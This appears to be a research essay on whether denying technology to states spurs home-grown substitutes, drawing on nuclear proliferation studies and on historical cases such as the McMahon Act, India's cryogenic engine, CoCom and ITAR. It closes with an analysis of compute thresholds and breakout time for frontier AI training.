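Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) uses data on 156 states from 1945 to 2000 to test whether "sensitive" nuclear assistance led to weapons. Assistance counted as sensitive if a supplier helped to design or build a bomb, provided a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Twelve states received it. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the risk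 of acquiring a bomb by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent.

Suppliers don't choose their customers at random, so Kroenig also matched aided states with unaided ones that were as similar as possible. This raised the estimated increase to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching can't correct for motives that the data leave out. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted China to be able to deter one. A state facing that threat had strong reasons to want a bomb even without help.

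The result also depends on very few countries. Of the nine that acquired the bomb, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. The finding held when Kroenig dropped any one of them, but it lost statistical significance when he dropped any two. North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, is hard to count as a fourth case, because it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by 1992, as Miller recounts, and Kroenig dates the Pakistani help it received to 1997. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that failed for lack of foreign help, although his list of recipients includes it, for French help with reprocessing from 1980.

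The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it is evidence against open access. Selling a state an enrichment plant gives it latent capability at once, and Kroenig's results suggest that some buyers go on to build weapons. Reactors seem to be different, since countries that had received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. Kroenig suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of peaceful technology for restraint may be working. If so, conditional access could do better than open access or refusal. Another possible explanation is that suppliers sold reactors mainly to states they already trusted.

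### Reactors, training and technical aid

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. It also found that even training scientists or supplying reactors, which many people consider innocuous, raised the risk. India, one of its case studies, fits this pattern well because Canada supplied it with a reactor.

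Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in aid from the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects nuclear technology. Miller counts their 2014 study among those linking technical help with the fuel cycle to a greater likelihood of seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that is already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

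Miller objects that cooperation agreements are a poor measure of nuclear energy programmes, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller instead looked at countries that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1954 and 2000. They started weapons programmes in 0.51 per cent of years, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries, a difference just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. Among countries whose reactors were already running, the rate was 0.17 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for the rest.

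Much of the apparent link between nuclear energy and weapons programmes came from industry, since countries with power reactors tend to be industrialised. In the model that allowed for this, industrial capacity multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about seven. A nuclear energy programme multiplied them by 1.4, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Miller found no clear effect of energy programmes in any of the nine models, and seven of the estimates were negative. Energy programmes also made little difference to success. Among states that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme obtained them, as did three of the eight without one.

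Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power. His percentages imply only about fifteen programme starts in some 6,200 country-years, about four of them in countries that had or were building reactors. In his simplest model, dropping Iran alone changes a nearly significant result to one that is nowhere near significant. The data can cast doubt on a large effect but can't exclude a modest one.

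Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right because they measured different things. Training and research links can give a country skills that a weapons programme needs. As Miller argues, a power programme also brings surveillance and dependence on suppliers, which make it riskier to work on a weapon. Twenty-eight countries began or inherited power reactors without ever pursuing a weapon, including threatened states such as Finland and East and West Germany.

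### Whether suppliers can hold the line

Denial can limit the spread of a technology only if states need what suppliers are withholding. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp's study of centrifuges found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges, by then or later, with a minimum of skill and staff. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now reach that level. Most of the countries that developed the machines themselves did so undetected. Kemp concludes that controls on technology will not be enough, and that institutions may have to concentrate on why states want weapons.

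Fuhrmann counts half as many successes with centrifuges. The two totals presumably use different standards, since building a few working machines is much easier than building a plant that runs reliably. That difference matters a great deal to a government that needs enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

If access stopped being a constraint by the 1980s, the number of latent states should have risen unless most governments didn't want the capability. Fuhrmann and Tkach's counts show no such rise. This supports Kemp's emphasis on motives, but it is also a problem for the exclusion argument. Suppliers tightened their controls from 1975 onwards, and if refusals had provoked many determined indigenous programmes, more plants should have appeared in the following decades. The controls may have provoked some programmes and discouraged others, but the totals could look the same if the controls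 had no effect.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, is more optimistic about suppliers, provided they can agree. She argues that rivalry among sellers explains much of the spread of nuclear technology, because without a cartel more suppliers means fiercer competition for customers. She also argues that great powers trying to stop the trade are most likely to succeed when one state dominates the world and least likely when several do, and that rivalry among them lowers the chances further. Her more recent book, *Market of Doom*, uses the same idea to explain why only ten states have acquired the bomb although more than thirty have sought it. When great powers are at odds, a buyer can play one seller off against another.

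The theory fits some of the record. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began during a thaw between Washington and Moscow, and its members now find agreement much harder. But the distribution of power has rarely changed since 1945, and the main periods available for comparison, the Cold War and the American predominance that followed, differed in many other ways. Gheorghe's warning about a world of several rival powers is plausible, but there has been little experience of such a world in the nuclear age.

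### Sanctions as threats

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), an earlier article by Miller, argues that sanctions work best as a threat. A government that depends on American trade or protection, and expects to lose it if it starts a weapons programme, will not start one. A government that starts one anyway has little to lose or has already decided to accept the losses, so imposing sanctions rarely changes its mind. Most of the visible cases are therefore failures, as with denial.

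Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did in later decades. Countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one.

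The timing doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the suppliers' guidelines and the 1978 law on nuclear exports all took effect in the same decade. Some of the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb had also already tried to build one, which would have reduced the number of new programmes anyway. The link with dependence is better evidence, since a general change in attitudes would not obviously have affected America's partners more than others. But those partners also tended to have American protection, so they had less need for a bomb.

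Pressure may do harm once a programme is under way. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, drew on more than 8,000 country-years from 14 datasets and, like the later article, found that coercion often backfires. This is compatible with Miller's finding that sanctions don't stop existing programmes. However, Petrovics's dataset has over 200 variables and few programmes to explain, so some variables are bound to look important by chance.

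US pressure over five nuclear deals in the 1970s had very different results. Suppliers proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, in each case citing a nuclear energy programme. Miller reports that the United States at least partly succeeded each time in blocking the sale or attaching stricter safeguards. Pakistan still built nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Iran eventually built enrichment plants. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes, although both faced dangerous neighbours.

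South Korea and Taiwan had begun those programmes before they started building power reactors. By the time Washington objected, both needed American help for their energy as well as their defence, so they had far more to lose than Pakistan did. South Korea still has no reprocessing plant. In Kroenig's data, Taiwan received French help with reprocessing in 1975, which shows that sensitive assistance doesn't always lead to a bomb. A later cooperation agreement with the United States required Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel altogether. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Taiwan was the second partner to accept that condition, after the United Arab Emirates in 2009.

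These two cases contradict the exclusion argument more clearly than any regression does. Denial prevented weapons and reduced latent capability, and neither state sustained a large secret programme in response. But the denial came from a protector with unusual leverage, which suppliers rarely have over the states they refuse.

### Security guarantees

An ally's promise of protection can also reduce a state's demand for nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) combined a statistical comparison of many states with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduced the likelihood that recipients would seek nuclear weapons, contrary to some recent scholarship. Kroenig's models offer weaker support for this. A defence pact with a nuclear-armed state lowered the risk of acquiring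 a bomb in two of the three models that included it, but the result disappeared among states that already had weapons programmes.

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that the only states to have decided they need the bomb for their security are very powerful ones and weak ones without a fully reliable promise of protection. On this view, suppliers can refuse technology to a weak state fairly safely if someone credibly promises to defend it, but refusing an unprotected state, such as Pakistan, leaves its motive intact.

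The main difficulty is separating the effects of reassurance and coercion in a statistical model, because both usually come from the same country. The United States gives its strongest promises to states it can also punish. Guarantees seem to do little to prevent latent capability, as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands show. A guarantee may therefore persuade a state not to go beyond latent capability without preventing it from developing that capability.

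### What these comparisons mean for each premise

How denial affects a state's demand for weapons depends on who refuses and what the state stands to lose. Evidence on sanctions and guarantees suggests that refusal and pressure from a protector usually reduce this demand, while coercion by a hostile power may increase it. This would explain why Iran and South Korea responded so differently, but they also differed in ideology, wealth and alliances. A handful of cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

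The evidence that states can build what suppliers withhold has probably become stronger over time. Kroenig's three decisive recipients first received help in 1958, 1959 and 1974, before or just as Kemp thinks access stopped being a constraint. If Kemp is right, a model that combines the 1950s with the 1990s exaggerates how much withholding technology achieves today. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) argues that the causes of proliferation have changed over time. But few new weapons programmes have begun since 1980, so researchers have little recent data for estimating the change.

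Most states stop below the weapons threshold, and the sharp fall in new programmes since 1980 is consistent with fear of penalties. But the data usually classify both deliberate hedgers and governments that never considered a bomb as countries without a weapons programme. Researchers can tell the two apart only from internal documents, like the Brazilian papers of 1979 and 1985.

The claim that denial produces more capability than the alternative is weakest when the alternative is open access, because selling enrichment and reprocessing plants spreads latency directly. Whether denial produces more capability than conditional access is unsettled. Kroenig's result for reactors supports conditional access, Fuhrmann's finding supports caution about any civilian help, and Miller's suggests that power programmes make little difference either way. A list of every request for an enrichment or reprocessing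 plant, with the supplier's answer and what the state built afterwards, would test the claim far better than any of these datasets. Researchers would still have to explain why suppliers agreed to sell to some states and not others.

Mehta and Whitlark disagree with Fuhrmann and Tkach over whether latency invites coercion or protects against it, and the question remains unresolved. After the 2015 nuclear agreement, Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. The attacks since June 2025 support that prediction, but a single country with exceptionally determined enemies can't settle a statistical dispute. The two studies measure different outcomes, and both depend on the same few dozen countries, which include wealthy American allies as well as Iran and North Korea. In a group that small, one or two bitter rivalries can easily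 change the result.

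## Technologies denied outside the nuclear field

The statistical studies cover one family of technology and rely on data from a few dozen countries. Governments have also withheld rocket engines, supercomputers and satellites from other states, and before any nuclear regime existed the United States withheld atomic secrets from its closest ally. These cases can be compared by what the supplier refused, what the other state already had, how long its substitute took to develop, how good the substitute was, and whether the supplier later relented.

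### Britain and the McMahon Act

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and their government expected the partnership to last. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

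In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb because they feared that the United States would retreat into isolation and that Britain would cease to be a great power. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952. It could move so quickly because its leading designers had worked on the American bomb.

The refusal probably had little effect on whether Britain built a bomb. In 1941 a British committee had recommended building one, and the idea of an independent deterrent was well established in London by 1943. With American help, Britain would probably have had a bomb sooner and for less money. The denial may also have been incomplete. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), a blog article, argues that close cooperation on atomic weapons continued unofficially for the whole twelve years.

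The British bomb was soon out of date, because the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb a month after the British test. Britain tested a working hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. The following July, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Britain's success gave the United States something to gain from sharing, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made it keener to work with allies. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Britain regained access after succeeding without it, as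 India did in 2008.

### India's rocket engine and supercomputer

A cryogenic engine burns hydrogen and oxygen chilled until liquid. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other engines do, which helps a rocket lift heavy communications satellites into high orbits. India arranged to buy two such engines, along with the technology to make more, from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency.

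The United States objected to the Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal because the technology could also be used in missiles. According to an American statement posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, all members of the Missile Technology Control Regime judged the deal inconsistent with their guidelines. In 1992 the United States banned most trade with Glavkosmos and India's space agency, ISRO, for two years. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), Russia formally suspended the contract in October 1993. Under a compromise, it still sold India seven finished engines, but without the technology.

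ISRO began developing its own engine in 1994. The first flight test, in April 2010, failed. The engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, helping to put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into orbit, according to the government's answer in the Lok Sabha (2014), the lower house of parliament. Ghoshal points out in *India's GSLV Mark III* that the rocket was still too weak for larger satellites. ISRO may also have had Russian help with the design. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, Indian space scientists claimed to have received drawings of the engine from Russian experts despite the American objections.

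The French company that made the engine for Europe's rockets had earlier offered India its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees, about a thousandth of what it wanted a decade later. ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on other rockets, according to a history cited in Frontline, an Indian magazine. The 1993 denial therefore made India develop at home a technology it had earlier chosen not to buy.

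The suppliers gained little security from the delay. Ghoshal argues that India had no good reason to base a long-range missile on a cryogenic engine, since it already had long-range missiles that used solid fuel. Some Indians suspected that Washington wanted to protect American launch companies. Thakur (2014), writing in an Indian military journal, mentions reports of this motive but does not establish it. NASA and ISRO later chose the rocket for a satellite they were building together.

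In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American Cray X-MP supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization cites delays in getting it and confidence in Indian talent as major reasons for the national supercomputing project that India launched in 1987. The government gave a new Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. The centre delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after about 300 person-years of work, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. A prototype had come second to an American machine among those tested at a show in Zurich in 1990. The full version sustained less than its theoretical speed.

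The PARAM ran on transputers, processors that the British company Inmos designed to work together in large numbers. American export rules had delayed India's purchase of a finished supercomputer, but Indian engineers could still buy the component that was hardest to make from abroad. The PARAM is good evidence that a skilled team can get round a narrow restriction, but we can't infer much from it about whether India could have made the chips.

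### China's supercomputer and space station

In early 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was China's Tianhe-2, which ran entirely on Intel processors. Its operators planned to roughly double its size that year, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. The US Commerce Department linked the machine to "nuclear explosive activities" and stopped the sale of Intel processors for the expansion. Intel told The Register (2015) that the government had refused its application for an export licence.

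In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that ran on Chinese-designed processors. It reached 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, and used less electricity. It held first place in the world ranking for two years.

The designers of TaihuLight had spent about five years on its processor, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, so they began about four years before the ban. The machine is therefore not proof that the ban backfired, though people often cite it as such. Any effect would have to appear in later machines, and TOP500 does credit the ban with prompting a more concerted effort to make such chips in China. One recent Chinese machine is LineShine, which the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen designed and built with partners (Dongarra 2026,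 *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*).

China's space station has a similar history. In 1992 the Chinese government approved a crewed space programme whose last stage was to be a station. China never became a partner in the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with the Chinese government without special permission. China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the basic structure in late 2022. Tiangong is much smaller than the international station, but no foreign partner can restrict how China uses it. The American ban cannot have caused the plan for a station, which was nineteen years older. At most, the ban removed the cheaper alternative of joining another station.

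### Soviet computers under CoCom

The Soviet Union is the strongest example of a state that fell behind while being denied technology. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from communist countries, and from 1958 it restricted computers. Soviet engineers had built continental Europe's first working stored-program computer in 1951. By the mid-1980s the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance disks, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

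Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom worked for practical purposes, though they acknowledge that it leaked badly. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, and Soviet agencies became expert smugglers.

Most of the evidence from the time, however, attributes the gap mainly to the Soviet system. The CIA's list of causes included central planning, secrecy between institutes, factories' preoccupation with quotas, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information, but not export controls. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report that called controls only "possibly" a factor in the Soviet lag in semiconductors. Soviet agencies also used imports poorly. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete computer memory factory with a capacity of 120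 million bits a year. The factory made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, which the CIA blamed on poor Soviet metal.

Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, traces much of the lag to Soviet leaders' own choices. In the 1950s and early 1960s they saw computers mainly as machines for scientific calculation and put too little money into making them. They also stopped Soviet specialists from travelling, which cut the specialists off from knowledge that the West was not withholding. In 1967 they announced a family of computers that could run the software of IBM's System/360. The software was easy to get because thousands of IBM's customers had it. Even so, the copying took as long as IBM had needed to develop the originals, and the results were less reliable. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran one of these machines for three hours a day instead of the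 prescribed fifteen because it overheated in a room without air conditioning.

The decision to copy suggests that relaxing controls can weaken a state's own programme more than tightening them does. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) observes that Soviet leaders diverted money from domestic computer research in 1967, within months of an American decision to let Eastern Europe license production lines for low-performance computers. Cappiello argues that the shift tied Soviet progress to Western firms and widened the gap with the West. The loss looks smaller in Goodman's account, because the home-designed machines were hard to program and factories probably built no more than 1,000 of the main series.

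With open access to Western technology, the Soviet Union would probably have had more and better computers but a smaller computer industry of its own. Western European countries let American companies take large shares of their markets, and most of their own manufacturers had trouble competing even at home. CoCom probably made Soviet computing worse, but by less than the gap with the West suggests.

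Research on East Germany indirectly supports the view that denial can hold a state back. East German spies supplied industry with Western technology, and the productivity gap with West Germany would have been larger without them, according to a 2020 economics paper summarised in ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). The technology they failed to obtain would presumably have helped too. But the paper measured the value of spying, which might have been smaller if East German factories had been able to buy everything openly.

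The best-known evidence that a CoCom breach mattered is the $30 billion estimate of the damage from machines sold to Soviet submarine makers. Merton notes that the estimate rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

### The cost to American satellite makers

Denial can also harm the supplier. In the late 1990s, Congress tightened export rules after a scandal over American satellite companies' dealings with Chinese rocket makers. From March 1999 the State Department regulated commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so exporters needed its approval even for sales to allies.

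American companies then lost much of the world satellite market. Merton gives their share as 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law* reports an industry association's estimate that the change in export law cost satellite makers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009. The French firm Alcatel, which announced an "ITAR-free" satellite without American parts, probably gained most. Its share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

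The size of the effect is uncertain, and sources disagree even about the American share before the decline. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites 63 per cent for 1996 to 1998, while satellite makers claimed 73 per cent for 1998. The larger loss estimates come from companies that wanted looser rules. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Demand from telecommunications companies collapsed in the same years, and European governments were already supporting their own space industries. The Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* (2019) describes much of the past evidence as anecdotal.

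The rules probably cost American firms some sales, though nobody has shown that they caused most of the decline. Alcatel's marketing is better evidence of this than the market shares, because a company has no reason to advertise the absence of American parts unless some customers want to avoid American rules. In 2014 the government returned export control of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department, except for sales to China. According to Merton, American companies have since regained about half the market, mainly because of new commercial space ventures.

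The rules were aimed at China, but the substitute in this case came from France. A government that counts only what its target builds would miss that drawback of its rules.

### When denial spurs a substitute

| Case | Item denied | Starting point | Time to a substitute | Quality | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | Nuclear information, 1946 | Scientists from the wartime project | 6 years | Working bomb, soon outdated | Restored in 1958 |
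| India, cryogenic engine | Technology transfer, 1993 | Experience with other rocket engines | 20 years | Adequate for satellites of about 2 tonnes | Seven finished engines, no technology |
| India, supercomputer | Prompt delivery of a Cray, 1980s | Engineers and imported chips | 4 years | Competitive among smaller machines | Chips never cut off |
| China, supercomputer | Intel processors, 2015 | Own processor, years in development | 1 year | Fastest in the world | None for the barred centres |
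| China, space station | Work with NASA, 2011 | Crewed programme since 1992 | 11 years | Smaller than the international station | None |
| Soviet Union, computers | Advanced machines, from 1958 | Own computers since 1951 | Never caught up | Unreliable copies, years late | CoCom ended in 1994 |

Existing skills explain much of the difference in speed. Britain and China already had people who had worked on the same technology, while India's engineers had no experience with cryogenic engines. But skill alone does not ensure success. Soviet computer designers were among the best in the world in the early 1950s, yet Soviet computing later fell behind.

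The kind of customer matters too. A bomb, a space station or a record-breaking supercomputer needs only one buyer, the state, which will put up with high costs and awkward equipment. The Soviet Union could meet such needs. The CIA judged in 1985 that it had enough computers for its high-priority, low-volume military and civilian projects, but that everyone else would face shortages and delays. Supplying thousands of factories and offices takes a large home market where customers can reject bad products, but Soviet customers couldn't, so manufacturers had little reason to improve. Galeev and Sastry observe that China, by contrast, can sell its technology abroad and recruit specialists from leading foreign companies.

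Other suppliers can help a state replace a technology it has been denied. India could build the PARAM because Inmos sold it chips, and Alcatel could offer customers a satellite without American parts. But a state that can buy elsewhere has less reason to make its own. The seven Russian engines let India launch its new rocket while ISRO was still developing its own engine, which made the delay less harmful and perhaps less urgent to end.

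A denied technology is also much easier to replace if it changes slowly. The Soviet engine that India wanted came from a cancelled moon-landing programme, and its design was still useful decades later. By the time the Soviet Union had copied IBM's System/360, IBM was selling a newer family. According to the US National Academies' *High-Performance Computing*, leading computing technology becomes ordinary within a few years. The advanced AI chips that the United States has withheld from China since 2022 are also improving quickly.

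These six cases suggest that a state denied a technology is most likely to produce a good substitute when it already has the skills, needs only a few copies for its own use, and can buy the hardest parts elsewhere, and when the technology changes slowly. However, work on several of the substitutes began before the refusal. Six cases are also too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly since the two Chinese successes met most of them at once.

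Like counts of latent states, this list is biased towards success, because reporters and historians seldom write about a team that disbanded after ten years. India's engine would have counted as a failure in 2010, sixteen years after work began. The M-2000 and M-3000, the first Soviet machines designed to run IBM's programs, failed to do so, and few people outside the field remember them. Refusals therefore lead to substitutes less often than famous examples suggest, though nobody knows how much less often.

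A fairer test covers everyone a refusal affected. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had proposed to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories. Firms that lost access raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the comparison group. Among Chinese companies that already supplied the controlled goods, related patent applications more than quadrupled.

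This is the best evidence that denial itself can stimulate research, because it includes firms that achieved nothing. But the patents do not show whether Chinese goods made up for the 55 per cent fall in the affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Officials kept goods on the list partly because they were more useful to China's armed forces, and the Chinese government may have been increasing its support for those industries anyway. Chinese firms in 2007 had skills and a huge home market, so the result may not apply to a small or poor country.

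## What latent capability in AI would consist of

Chinese firms that lost access to American goods in 2007 spent more on research, but research spending alone doesn't show how close a country is to making the technology its suppliers refused to sell it. Analysts use breakout time to measure this for nuclear weapons. For AI, they would first have to decide which equipment and people a state needs to produce a frontier model fairly quickly, and what would count as having produced one.

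### Chips, factories, people, weights and electricity

Installed compute is the closest counterpart in AI to a hall of centrifuges. Both do a measurable amount of work each day, and both can switch from civilian to restricted work with little rebuilding. A data centre that runs AI models for customers can train one instead, provided that fast enough links connect its chips. Foreign ownership makes a state's compute harder to count, because chips on its territory often belong to a company based abroad. If a foreign government can order that company to switch them off, they add little to the host's latent capability.

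Chip manufacture determines how long the capability lasts. A state with many chips and no factory can train models until its chips wear out or fall too far behind. Factories are also the slowest part to acquire, since the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China is the only state facing heavy technology denial that is trying to build the whole chain at scale.

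Researchers supply the methods, some of which anyone can download. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the recipes and text collections published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier model, and they could not test methods that leading developers keep secret. A state without an advanced laboratory therefore mostly lacks the unpublished methods and people who have kept tens of thousands of chips working on one job for months.

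Trained weights are a finished product, but they can also be the starting point for more training. A developer with a partly trained model can resume its training, much as Iran could have enriched its 60 per cent uranium further.

Electricity is easy to overlook because most countries have plenty of it, though seldom concentrated in one place. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, calculates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest AI data centres now need almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Even a rich buyer needs time to build such a site. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre and about 4 months for the fastest frontier facility completed so far.

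### Where the threshold would be

Legislators have set thresholds for frontier AI in terms of training compute, which developers can estimate before a run begins. There is no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date to define which states have frontier AI.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Companies may exceed these thresholds freely, but they take on legal duties when they do. An American export rule of January 2025 came closer to a threshold between states, because it would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.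 The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

A ban exists only in proposals. Finke analyses a hypothetical agreement among the NATO members and China that caps the compute for any one training run, following a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. That draft would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, well below outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Leading developers had passed 10^26 by early 2025. A cap of 10^24 would therefore require them to stop training at a scale they already use, whereas the nuclear treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

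A compute threshold also does not settle whether a state crosses it by downloading a model that someone else trained. If possession counts, every state crosses as soon as a developer publishes the weights. If only training counts, a state could hold a very capable model and still be below the threshold. Possession matters more for preventing misuse, but training matters more for judging whether a state could keep up after being cut off.

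### Breakout time for a training run

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 35 per cent of their maximum. Together they perform 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10^24 a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 33 days, and one of 10^27 takes about 330.

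The same arithmetic gives the number of chips a state would need to finish in 33 days and the power they would draw, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling.

| Training compute | Time with 100,000 chips | Chips to finish in 33 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 100,000 | 140 MW |
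| 10^27 FLOP | 330 days | 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW |

Better methods shorten these times, as more chips do. If a developer learns to get the same performance from half the compute, the 33 days become about 17 and the 330 become 165. A state that had stopped a run at nine-tenths of 10^26 FLOP could also, in principle, finish it in little more than three days.

Like nuclear breakout estimates, the calculation covers only the step that is easiest to measure. It leaves out the trial runs before a large one, data collection, and the later training that makes a model useful. It also assumes the chips are already running in one place. A state with 100,000 chips in storage and no suitable data centre would need at least four more months, even at the fastest pace on record.

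Finke uses build times to decide how much notice a state should give before it leaves an agreement. The worrying case is a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build the facility. Members would need time to stay ahead of it, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had shorter notice periods, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A rival that buys chips quickly could also give members a legal ground for leaving, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

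### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

A cap on compute doesn't stop progress, as Finke acknowledges, because developers keep improving their data and methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve: six, seven and a half, and eight months. If it halves every eight months, performance that took 10^26 FLOP would take an eighth as much compute two years later, and the state with 100,000 chips could reach it in four days. Patel and Han's two factors, if they simply multiply, imply that the compute needed halves more slowly, about every 13 months.

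Progress may also come in jumps. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

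The curve doesn't show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to larger and larger runs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set was small.

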